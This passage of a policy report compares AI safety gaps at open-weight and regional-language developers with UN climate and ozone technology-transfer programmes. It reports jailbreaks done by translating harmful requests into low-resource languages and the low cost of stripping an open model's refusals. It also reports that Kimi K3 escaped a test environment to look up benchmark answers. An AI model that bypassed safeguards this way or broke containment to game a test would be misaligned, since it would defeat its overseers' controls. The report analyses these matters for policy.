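The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed the language gap in a November 2026 brief on capacity-building. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that AI models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages. Their safety protections are also easier to bypass in some languages with little training text.

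An early experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into languages including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of a group of low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so these figures can't be used to judge current models, but the panel's finding suggests that the problem persists.

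Small developers partly inherit the language gap, which also appeared in GPT-4, a model from one of the richest developers in the world. A team that adapts a leading open-weight model for Zulu speakers starts with whatever protection the original developer achieved in Zulu, and it may have no Zulu tests to measure that protection. The panel recommends developing evaluation sets with native speakers so that countries can check for themselves. Someone has to pay those speakers, but a company earns little revenue from a small language.

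### How much the gap matters

A weakly protected model can do little damage if it isn't very capable, so the danger of the safety gap depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI's average, cited earlier, is four months, a difference in ability it describes as similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the true lag in general ability. CAISI also estimates that Chinese models typically trail American ones by about eight months.

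The lag seems to be shorter for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute warned that open-weight models might not match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon came close to matching it on at least some tests. In an analysis that Anthropic published in late September, described in Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200.

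Price also matters to attackers. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but a criminal could run it dozens of times for the price of one Opus run.

A lag of several months gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals have similar ability without safeguards. UK AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. But developers of both closed and open-weight models keep improving them, so each new open-weight release is more dangerous than the last even if the lag never shrinks. Similarly, the central warning of the July 2026 *Preliminary Report* by the UN's Independent International Scientific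 Panel on AI is that safeguards for AI in general cannot keep pace with capabilities.

### Do developers lack the means or the motive?

One explanation for the gap is that less-resourced developers lack access to safety techniques, money or staff. The other is that they have access to these but little reason to use them for safety. Safety work can weaken a model or delay its release, customers may not ask for it, and often no law requires it.

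Among the larger companies, those with more money are not generally safer, and even inexpensive safety measures are not standard. This suggests that access is not their main obstacle. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion by July. A safety programme ten times the size of the hypothetical budget above would cost less than 2% of that revenue, and publishing the results of a free test would cost almost nothing.

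Wealthy laboratories also differ from one another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. The figure was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Google can afford any safety measure that OpenAI can, so the difference presumably reflects priorities, or at least how each company weighs refusing bad requests against annoying honest users.

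GLM-5.2's results also seem consistent with Z.ai responding to its customers. The model did comparatively well against hijacking, which harms the business paying for it, but worse when asked biology questions or asked to build attacks, where the victims are strangers. This is only one model, and the pattern may have another cause. Closed models get much of their protection against misuse from filters, which a company that publishes its weights can't enforce. But publishing the weights is also a business decision, and Z.ai made it knowing that it couldn't enforce filters.

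The access explanation still partly applies to these companies. Z.ai can hire engineers, but it may struggle to find biologists who know which answers are dangerous. The best tests are also often secret, including CAISI's biology questions, and a developer can't easily train its model against a danger it can't measure.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI gave an unusually clear account of one safety decision when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The skill came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in its training exercises, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking.

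The company removed the security material from both places, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and measured the effect. In the test, the model received the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released version succeeded on 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3, as Constantin reported.

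The model's hacking score rose by 57.2 points without the cuts, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. That would inconvenience an attacker who needs one particular exploit, but would hardly affect one who can choose among many targets. By Moonshot AI's own count, DeepSeek's rival open-weight model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so a criminal who wanted the best free hacking tool could use that model instead.

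The company's stated aim, as AsiaOne reported, was to avoid publishing weights that would raise the highest level of hacking ability available in any model, which is a narrower goal than making the model safe. By that standard, the cuts may have been unnecessary if the uncut version would also have remained behind the best closed models. But the cuts did put Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the DeepSeek model, when the uncut version would have been ahead of it, and that matters for a company that does not want to be the one that made things worse.

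Several pressures could have prompted the choice by giving Moonshot AI good reason to look responsible. In July the British and American institutes had reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking. In August, according to Constantin, the model drew more scrutiny after it escaped from a test environment and went online to look for the answers to a benchmark. The White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. The Decoder reports that a US official also accused it of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model.

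In the week before the launch, China also proposed rules that would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws. A downloadable model with strong hacking skills might well fall under such rules. But changing the training data and retraining the model must have taken longer than a week, so the draft can't have originally prompted these changes unless the company knew about the rules in advance. It may have expected new rules, since Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, had reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent.

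Outsiders cannot tell which of these pressures mattered most, or whether the staff were simply worried about what they had built. But none of these explanations involves a new technique. Researchers had already published filtering methods and code, and Moonshot AI had the staff to apply the idea and measure the result. The company's motive seems to be what changed, which is good evidence that motive had been the main obstacle.

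Another explanation for the cuts' modest effect is that much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming, and no laboratory can reliably remove one without harming the other. Moonshot AI had a commercial reason not to cut deeper, since coding is one of the model's main selling points. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But even a company willing to lose some sales would not have known exactly what to remove. Since there is no reliable technique to transfer yet, the open-weight laboratories need joint research on this problem more than they need training courses.

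The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot AI did train Kimi K3 on Anthropic's outputs, the model would have learned little advanced hacking from them, because Anthropic's filters block such answers. This might explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. In that case, Anthropic's filters inadvertently helped limit the hacking ability of another company's model. The limit did not last, judging by the jump from 33.3% to 81% after Moonshot AI trained the model further.

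Z.ai showed a different kind of restraint when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company did so because the model had become better at exploiting software flaws. The delay gave defenders some more time but no lasting protection, since anyone with about $1,200 can now remove the model's refusals.

### Did promises and laws change what companies do?

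At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would treat as intolerable and how they would stay below it. Four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with a published policy of this kind. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, so 60% had kept the most basic part of the promise. The list includes Magic, a small coding start-up, but not IBM, Samsung or Z.ai, which had signed under its former name, Zhipu AI. Writing a framework takes a few capable people and some weeks, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the missing ones. A better excuse is that some of the eight were not building frontier models, which the promise was about. Z.ai staff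 have since helped to write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, so the company had people who understood the subject.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took weeks to publish safety information about it. TIME reported in August that 60 UK parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so there was no penalty for breaking them.

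Companies have a stronger incentive to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and violating the Act can bring fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

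xAI's behaviour is the best sign that the code had some effect. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline, then published the framework in August, within weeks of the Act's duties for such models taking effect. The timing may be a coincidence, and one company is not much evidence. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the effect is difficult to separate from what they were doing anyway, because all three had published frameworks even before the Seoul summit. Outsiders also see little of the new paperwork. Companies send their detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish at most a summary.

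The law also doesn't reach most less-resourced developers. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the LatamGPT team's additional training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 297 billion tokens took about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly 1% of the threshold. The threshold is sensible, since a regional-language model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but it means the safety chapter will not lead small developers to test more.

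### Where access is the real obstacle

The access explanation fits builders of regional-language models much better. LatamGPT cost $550,000 in total. At the prices assumed earlier, one safety engineer for a year would have taken 22% of that, and the full programme 35%. A team with that budget might reasonably spend it on training the model and leave the safety tests to whoever uses it, which is roughly what happened.

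Some of what these teams lack can't be bought. SEA-Guard's developers had a motive to work on safety, since their project was to build a safeguard, but they left out languages for which no benchmark existed. The UN panel's brief also stresses that computing power and the number of people trained are only part of what a country needs. It also needs expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems, and these take longer to build.

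Adapters are harder to judge because most of the evidence about them is anecdotal. The team behind UlizaMama built an automated auditor though no law singled out maternal-health chatbots, presumably because bad advice would hurt the women it was trying to help. A company that adapts a model to write advertisements has less at stake. Many adapters may also not know that fine-tuning can weaken the original safety training. In that case they lack information rather than money or motive, and a short notice from the base model's developer could supply it.

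A transfer programme could find out cheaply how many adapters are willing but unable. It could offer several hundred teams free tests in a few languages, and give half of them a few days of an engineer's time. If few teams in either group ran the tests before their next release, the obstacle would probably be a lack of motivation. If many teams with an engineer ran them but few without one did, it would be worth paying for more engineers.

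## What have the UN climate technology bodies achieved?

For more than a decade, the UN climate bodies have offered free expert help to developing countries that want to adopt cleaner technology. The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) has steadily completed small advisory projects, and most recipients who answered a survey liked them. But few of the projects have led to large investments, and the centre has rarely followed up on their results.

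Most of the recent evidence comes from UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review* (2026). The UNFCCC secretariat, which serves the 1992 climate convention, hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to examine the CTCN's work from 2021 to 2025.

### From a promise to an institution

The 1992 pledge, in Article 4.5 of the convention, set no sum of money or deadline and created no body to carry it out. The words "as appropriate" also left developed countries plenty of room to decide how much to do. Article 4.7 gave developing countries some leverage by making the extent of their own climate action depend on whether developed countries delivered the promised finance and technology.

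Governments then spent 18 years working out how to put the pledge into practice. They set up an expert group in 2001. In 2008 they approved a programme of about $50 million under the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries. In 2010 they created the Technology Mechanism, which consists of the Technology Executive Committee and the CTCN.

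Article 10 of the 2015 Paris Agreement assigned the same two bodies to serve the new treaty. It commits all countries to strengthen their cooperation on technology and entitles developing countries to support, including money. The wording is firmer than in 1992, but the article still sets no amount and no formula for dividing the cost among donors.

The Technology Executive Committee studies policy and advises governments. The CTCN provides technical assistance, training and information. Neither pays for projects such as wind farms or factories, so a country that wants one has to apply to a separate fund, usually the Green Climate Fund, the GEF or the Adaptation Fund, each with its own criteria and timetable. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund does pay for projects.

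The committee's influence is hard to measure, because a government that adopts a sensible policy may have had many advisers. According to the UNFCCC's third review, the two bodies now coordinate well on strategy and reporting but less well on providing assistance. In 2019 they began developing a common system for monitoring their results, and they were still discussing it when the review ended.

### How a request becomes a project

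An agriculture ministry that wants advice on efficient irrigation must apply to the CTCN through its country's "national designated entity", the office that the government has named as its contact for climate technology. This office checks that the idea fits the national climate plan and submits the request. Most of the offices that described their workload in the survey hear from only one or two potential applicants a year.

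CTCN staff assess the request against a list of priorities, which the centre's Advisory Board narrowed in 2024. If the request passes, they draw up a response plan that sets out the work. The centre then usually invites bids from its Network, a pool of 975 consultancies, universities and other organisations, and the winning bidder carries out the plan. The result is typically a study, a technology road map or a draft regulation, and occasionally a pilot project. For much of its history, the centre has limited each project to about $250,000.

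Figures in UNFCCC's review allow a rough estimate of how long the centre takes to handle a request. In 2025 it had 17 requests under review, 54 projects in design and 62 under way. Over the five years, it had an average of about 117 requests and projects across all stages and completed about 29 projects a year. At that rate, a typical request would take about four years from submission to completion. This estimate is too high if countries withdrew many requests, or if the yearly counts include everything that passed through a stage during the year, but even two years would be a long wait.

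The reviewers found that planning, bidding and implementation all took longer than the centre's benchmarks. Some help was no longer relevant by the time it arrived. Members of the Network described similar problems, including cases in which the centre selected an organisation but never notified it.

A two-year wait is awkward for an irrigation study, but it would make most help with AI safety useless. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and the hypothetical health-assistant company described earlier would release 12 new versions in two years. Requiring developers to apply through governments would also exclude many less-resourced ones. A start-up in Toronto couldn't apply under the CTCN's rules because Canada counts as a developed country, and one in Nairobi would first have to interest a government office in its filter.

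### What the centre delivered

The CTCN completed 147 assistance projects in the five years, close to its target of 30 a year. Only two covered more than one country, although the centre has promoted multi-country projects as a way to save money. Countries requested only two such projects between 2021 and 2024. Some contact offices liked the idea of sharing the cost of addressing a common problem, while others complained that the slowest country delays the others.

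Contact offices and the organisations that received assistance both rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. UNFCCC's reviewers blamed lower relevance ratings on small budgets, too little involvement of local partners, mismatched expectations and a preference for remote work over fieldwork. Some contact offices reported poor work by subcontractors, and some Network members worried about foreign consultants who didn't know the local context. These complaints matter for AI safety because much of the useful knowledge in that field is tacit or depends on the local language.

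The number of training participants rose from 889 in 2021 to 3,067 in 2025, well above the target of 1,000 to 1,500, while the number of training events fell from 26 to 17. If the two counts cover the same events, average attendance grew from about 34 people to 180. An event of that size can make officials aware of what technologies exist, but it is a poor way to teach people how to use them.

The centre also helped countries produce 68 policies, strategies, plans, laws, agreements and regulations in 2025, compared with a target of ten, so the target was probably too low. The count also gives laws the same weight as plans that countries may never carry out.

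### Why so few projects found larger funding

The record is weakest on turning advice into investment. The UNFCCC's reviewers concluded that the centre's cooperation with the climate funds had produced few larger projects. They named some exceptions. The Green Climate Fund's project preparation facility supported a project involving Kenya Commercial Bank, and the GEF paid for projects in Tanzania and Uganda that grew out of national assessments of technology needs.

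Part of the reason is that the bodies are separate. The funds' priorities change, so a study that matched them when the CTCN designed it may no longer do so when the consultants finish. The official who deals with the CTCN is often not the one who deals with the Green Climate Fund, and the two may hardly talk to each other. Banks and companies tend to join the discussion only after the plan is written.

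The centre did better where a funder was involved from the start. The CTCN helps to run the Adaptation Fund Climate Innovation Accelerator, which supported 25 pilot projects in 23 countries between 2020 and 2025. The programme helped to raise $17 million to expand such work, an average of $680,000 per pilot, mainly by helping innovators to get money from the Adaptation Fund itself. Some of this success may be due to unusually promising applicants rather than the accelerator's structure. But innovators whose pilots succeeded had an obvious place to ask for more money.

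Relying on another body's budget also carries risks. National assessments of technology needs, which help countries decide what to ask for, depended partly on the Green Climate Fund's money for preparatory work. The fund began requiring countries to submit a national strategy first, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the CTCN, also changed its priorities. The number of assessments completed with the fund's support fell from 11 in 2022 to four in 2023, and to one each in 2024 and 2025.

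### How good is the evidence?

The review is based on documents, 22 detailed interviews and an online survey. These provide fairly good evidence of what the centre delivered and how the process works, but much weaker evidence of whether the help changed anything.

Ernst & Young sent the survey to 105 beneficiaries, and 22 completed it. The satisfaction score among contact offices comes from 33 respondents, and only 17 answered the questions about how well the assistance went, including whether it was on time. People who had a good experience may be more likely to reply, and governments that hope for more free help have some reason to answer favorably. Nearly a quarter of the emails to contact offices bounced, which is worrying because every request has to go through one of those offices.

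Some percentages in UNFCCC's review are also less reliable than they look. The reviewers report that 63% of contact offices viewed the multi-country approach positively, but only eight people answered that question, five of them positively.

Even the review's basic counts conflict. In the main text, 48% of requests in 2021 were for cutting emissions and 29% were for adapting to climate change, and the reviewers conclude that the centre has since moved towards adaptation. But in the annex, adaptation alone falls from 49% of requests in 2021 to 31% in 2025, which would mean a move away from it. The two sets may classify requests differently, but either way they aren't reliable evidence of the centre's priorities.

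The 22 interviewees included CTCN staff, members of its Advisory Board, UN officials, fund managers, two donors and four national contact offices. None represented an organisation that had received assistance or a Network member that had delivered it. The reviewers also had no comparison group, such as countries whose requests the centre had turned down. Some of the new regulations and road maps would presumably have appeared without the centre's help.

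The most serious gap is that the centre doesn't systematically check on projects after they end. It introduced a form for this in 2024 and piloted it in 2025. Without such checks, nobody can say how many of the 147 projects led to working technology, let alone how much pollution they prevented. An AI programme could follow up more easily by rerunning the same safety tests on a developer's next model to see whether the scores had improved.

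### How short of money is it?

The reviewers call the centre's limited budget its main challenge. The table below gives the figures from annex VII of the review, in millions of US dollars.

| Year | Cash received | Funds available at year end | Share without donor restrictions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 12.4 | 23.1 | 15% |
| 2021 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 16% |
| 2022 | 14.2 | 27.5 | 32% |
| 2023 | 9.4 | 20.4 | 47% |
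| 2024 | 4.7 | 32.5 | 44% |
| 2025 | 9.8 | 21.3 | 51% |

The centre received $50.2 million from 2021 to 2025, or about $10 million a year. Divided among roughly 150 developing countries, that is $67,000 each per year, about a third of what the hypothetical 20-person AI company would spend on its safety programme. The five-year total comes to about $342,000 per completed project, but it also had to cover training, events and the centre's staff.

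The centre's income is erratic as well as small. It fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, then doubled in 2025. The centre depends on voluntary contributions from a few governments, and UNFCCC's reviewers expect these to decline. Such funding makes it hard to hire good engineers on permanent contracts. The reviewers found frequent understaffing, high turnover and long periods under interim leaders, which slowed the projects.

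But the table also suggests that lack of money is only part of the problem. At the end of 2025 the centre had more than two years' worth of income available, and donors had placed no restrictions on about $10.8 million of it. Some of this money was presumably set aside for projects already under way. The total also rose by $12.1 million in 2024, when only $4.7 million came in, so the year-end figures may include money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Even so, slow contracting and too few staff probably kept the centre from using all the money it had.

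### Which faults persisted after 2021?

The second independent review, published in 2021, made seven recommendations. The third review describes what the centre did about each of them.

| Recommendation in 2021 | What the centre did | Situation in the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise more money | Adopted a fundraising strategy and created a post for it | Income lower than in 2021 and still unpredictable |
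| Check results after projects end | Designed a follow-up form and tried it out in 2025 | Checks still not systematic |
| Improve communication with the host agencies | Moved from two managing agencies to one | Better coordination, but slower approvals |
| Involve Network members more | Expanded the Network and drafted a strategy | Many members never bid for work |
| Support national contact offices | Held regional forums and began offering logistical help | Most offices still lack money and other resources |
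| Study countries' needs before planning | Consulted contact offices, donors and others | Largely done |
| Match countries with technology suppliers | Held networking events and opened an office in South Korea | Most contacts end after an introduction |

The centre responded to all seven earlier recommendations, but in several cases it produced a strategy, a form or an event without fixing the underlying problem. The clearest success was the consultation on countries' needs, which was also one of the cheapest measures. The new recommendations again call for more diverse funding, systematic checks on results, a more active Network and better matchmaking.

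UNEP originally ran the centre with UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, but took over full management in 2023, with mixed results. According to UNFCCC, interviewees found the single chain of command clearer. But the centre lost some of UNIDO's technical specialists and part of its regional presence. Interviewees also found that raising funds, allocating them and approving projects took longer. UNEP's administrative and financial rules are part of the reason the centre has struggled to attract donations from companies and charitable foundations.

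A large organisation that hosts a small technical service gives it legal standing, offices and the trust of governments. But the host's purchasing rules may suit multi-year programmes better than a request for three weeks of an expert's time.

### The dispute over causes

Developing countries have long argued that technology transfer falls short because developed countries have not paid for it, and because patents make new technology expensive. Before the 2010 decision that created the Technology Mechanism, some of them proposed relaxing patent rights on climate technology or creating a fund to buy licences. Developed countries refused to weaken patents, which they regarded as the reason companies invest in research. Neither the 2010 decision nor the Paris Agreement mentions patents.

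In the UNFCCC's review, a few funding agencies complained that the centre's scope remains so broad that its strategic direction has become unclear. Donors also want better evidence of results before they give more. The centre has narrowed its work to five themes, including energy and transport, but some countries have called this a "top-down" approach that makes it harder to get the help they need. The centre can't easily satisfy both groups, because focusing on fewer subjects means turning down requests that governments consider important.

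The patent argument seems weak as an explanation of the CTCN's own record. The centre mostly produces studies, plans and regulations, which don't require patent licences. When 11 contact offices described what had limited the results in their countries, the summary of their answers listed low budgets, slow responses and assistance that was "too soft", but not patents. Patents may matter more when a country tries to manufacture the equipment, but few CTCN projects get that far.

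The complaint about finance is stronger. Ten million dollars a year can't transform the technology of 150 countries, and the great majority of the contact offices told the reviewers they lacked the resources to do their job. In 1992, developed countries promised to help pay for technology transfer, but the centre depends on voluntary contributions from a few of them. The conference of governments and the Advisory Board have also given the centre new tasks without new money.

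However, a lack of money doesn't fully excuse the lack of evidence. If it cost $10,000 to revisit a finished project and write a short report on what had happened, revisiting all 147 would have cost about $1.5 million, or 3% of the centre's income over the period. The second review had recommended dedicated funding for this. The centre could at least have examined a random sample of 30 for $300,000, which would have given donors far more information than a satisfaction score.

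Donors also contribute to the problem they complain about. When they give money for one year or one type of project, the centre can't easily use it to pay staff to follow up on projects from four years ago. It would be sensible for donors to commit several years of unrestricted money and for the centre to spend a fixed share of it on measuring results. That hasn't happened, perhaps because each side would have to commit before the other did.

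### What governments decided in 2025 and 2026

Governments decided much of the centre's future before they saw the third review. In November 2025, at the COP30 climate conference in Belém, they extended the centre's term to the end of 2041, according to UNFCCC. Ernst & Young had started the review only two months earlier and didn't report until August 2026. Under the draft decision (UNFCCC, 2025), the centre's revised functions take effect in 2027, and the next review of its term and functions starts in 2039. A long term makes it easier for the centre to plan and recruit, but it also removes governments' main opportunity to make renewal conditional on better results.

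They also opened a competition to host the centre. It attracted 22 proposals, but only six contained all the required information. A panel of ten members of the CTCN's Advisory Board and the Technology Executive Committee evaluated them. A draft from June 2026, UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), named UNEP as host for five years, with two possible five-year extensions.

Negotiators had still not settled their old dispute over who should pay. One version of the draft invited developed countries to provide "adequate, predictable and sustained financial resources". The other spread the cost among governments, climate funds, companies, foundations, the host and the Network's own members. The draft also contained three versions of a paragraph on whether UNEP should work with other organisations. Two of them named UNIDO, the centre's former joint manager, and the UN's project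 services office, which specialises in purchasing and might help with the delays.

The decision was left to COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference overran to become the longest in the history of the talks, and that governments failed to agree on its main political text. They did adopt seven decisions on technology, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, who consider the one that finalised the centre's host the most significant. The host was presumably UNEP, the only organisation named for the role in the June draft.

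The centre lost specialists and regional staff because of its last change of management, which is a reasonable argument for keeping UNEP as host. But the third review traced many of the delays to UNEP's procedures. Unless UNEP simplifies how it hires consultants and approves projects, countries will probably wait about as long as they do now.

COP30 also created the Belém Technology Implementation Programme, which is meant to move countries from planning technology to using it. That is the right problem to work on, because few of the centre's projects attract larger funding. The programme will run until at least 2034, according to UNFCCC's *A new era for climate technology to support developing countries*. The two technology bodies must include it in their work plans, hold global and regional dialogues, and report on progress every year. The decision invites but does not require the climate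 funds, development banks and private companies to support the programme.

After one year, the programme consists mainly of a schedule. Governments and other organisations can propose topics for the dialogues by 1 July each year, starting in 2026, according to CTCN's *COP 30 CMA 7 mandates* (2026). The first global dialogue is due in June 2027, 19 months after governments created the programme.

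## Why did ozone and solar technology spread further?

Solar panels and substitutes for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer have reached almost every country, with little help from advisory bodies like the CTCN. Governments spread the ozone substitutes through a treaty that set deadlines and paid factories in developing countries to meet them. Solar panels spread mainly because some richer countries subsidised demand and Chinese manufacturers made them cheap.

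### How the Montreal Protocol works

For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, make insulating foam and propel aerosol sprays. CFCs are cheap and don't burn, but they drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

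Developed countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996, apart from small exemptions. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got more time. They had to freeze their use in July 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's expert panel. Besides its political benefit, the delay meant that companies in richer countries had usually tested the substitutes and brought down their price before developing countries had to rely on them.

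Governments later added other chemicals to the treaty. Many factories had adopted HCFCs as a stopgap because HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do. Developing countries must give them up almost entirely by 2030 and completely by 2040. HFCs don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and under the 2016 Kigali Amendment most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045.

The treaty also limits trade with countries that stay outside it. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members or import products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that refused to join would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more each time another country joined.

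In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund to the Montreal Protocol to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Developed countries contribute according to their shares of the UN budget, with no country paying more than 22%. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the Executive Committee that approves projects, so neither side can outvote the other. In later agreements, the committee released money in instalments as each country met its targets.

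By June 2026 the committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, worth about $4.5 billion, and 86% of them were complete. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the projects have phased out 510,094 "ODP tonnes" of production and consumption since 1991, a unit that weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. Dividing the funding by this tonnage gives about $8.80 per ODP-weighted kilogram, although some of the money went to projects on HFCs, which don't count towards the tonnage.

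The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, including $429 million carried over from earlier years. That is about $322 million a year, more than 30 times the CTCN's income. The money is also more dependable. According to UNEP's accounts, donors paid about 95% of what they pledged for 1991 to 2008.

### What a factory conversion cost

The fund's staff and agencies calculate a grant by comparing the factory's costs with and without the conversion. They start with the price of new equipment and training, add any increase in running costs for a limited period, and subtract savings from the new process. UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* also covers patents, royalties, retraining and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. The fund doesn't pay for any share of a factory owned by a company from a developed country.

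Gacol, a Nigerian company with 70 staff, made about 1,067 refrigerators and freezers a year in the mid-1990s. It used a total of 2.8 tonnes of CFCs a year, with CFC-11 to blow the insulating foam and CFC-12 as the coolant. UNIDO's *Investment Project for phasing out of CFC's at Gacol Nigeria Ltd* proposed replacing CFC-11 with cyclopentane and CFC-12 with HFC-134a. Cyclopentane is flammable, so the factory would need an underground storage tank, gas detectors, ventilation, fire protection and antistatic floors. It would also need new equipment for filling the cooling circuits. Staff would learn to run and maintain the machines and test the redesigned models.

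| Item | Proposed cost |
|---|---:|
| Equipment, training and expert services | $532,450 |
| Extra running costs for six months | $2,822 |
| UNIDO's overheads, at 13% | $69,585 |
| **Total requested from the fund** | **$604,857** |

The extra running costs are only about $5 per appliance, so once somebody had paid for the equipment, Gacol would have had little reason to go back to CFCs. But the total is $216 per kilogram of yearly CFC use, compared with an average of $12.17 for the fund's refrigeration projects by the end of 2002. The proposal gives $12.37 per kilogram, which doesn't match its own quantities.

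Gacol was expensive because even a small factory needs a tank and gas detectors. The Algerian panel maker Batimetal was a much larger user, at 110 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. UNIDO's *Phasing out of CFC 11 in the manufacture of sandwich panels* proposed to end that use for $1,768,450, or only $16 per kilogram. Nearly half of the total, $850,000, was for two years of higher running costs.

The UN agencies found cheaper ways to reach small factories. In India, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) grouped 122 small foam makers into one project, had an Indian manufacturer design a simple foaming machine, and bought the machines in bulk. In Brazil and Mexico, it worked through "system houses", firms that mix foam chemicals and advise their customers. A small factory could then buy a suitable mixture without developing one. AI adapters rely on the developers of base models in a similar way, and one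 improvement to a base model could reach thousands of adapters.

The incremental-cost method depends on guesses about what the factory would otherwise have spent. For one new type of foam, UNEP reported that small changes in the assumptions could greatly change the total. The fund's staff could not settle on a figure.

### How engineers passed on the know-how

A factory that changes its coolant also has to redesign its refrigerators, and many recipients had never properly redesigned one. UNIDO's *Ozone-friendly industrial development* (2003) describes how the agency's consultants taught them. A consultant visited the factory, gave a short course and took several appliances away to redesign in a laboratory. Meanwhile, the factory's engineers redesigned a matching batch, with advice by email. The two sides then compared results, and the consultant went through any differences on the next visit.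 The local engineers redesigned the remaining models themselves and could ask for advice for another year.

This exercise taught the engineers tacit knowledge and tested whether they had learned it. It was far more demanding than a webinar for 180 people and required a budget for several visits.

UNIDO took similar care over safety by hiring TÜV, a German inspection body, to check the design, installation and operation of the whole production line rather than just certify each machine. UNIDO reports no safety problems at any of its conversions to flammable gases, though it was judging its own work. It also says that the newest refrigerator technology reached developing countries within two years of its introduction in Western Europe.

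Technology for compressors, the pumps that drive the cooling circuit, was harder to transfer. Manufacturers compete on small gains in efficiency and keep their designs secret, so UNIDO struggled to find anyone willing to share them. An AI programme would probably have the same difficulty when a safety technique also gives its owner a commercial advantage.

### How much did the fund itself contribute?

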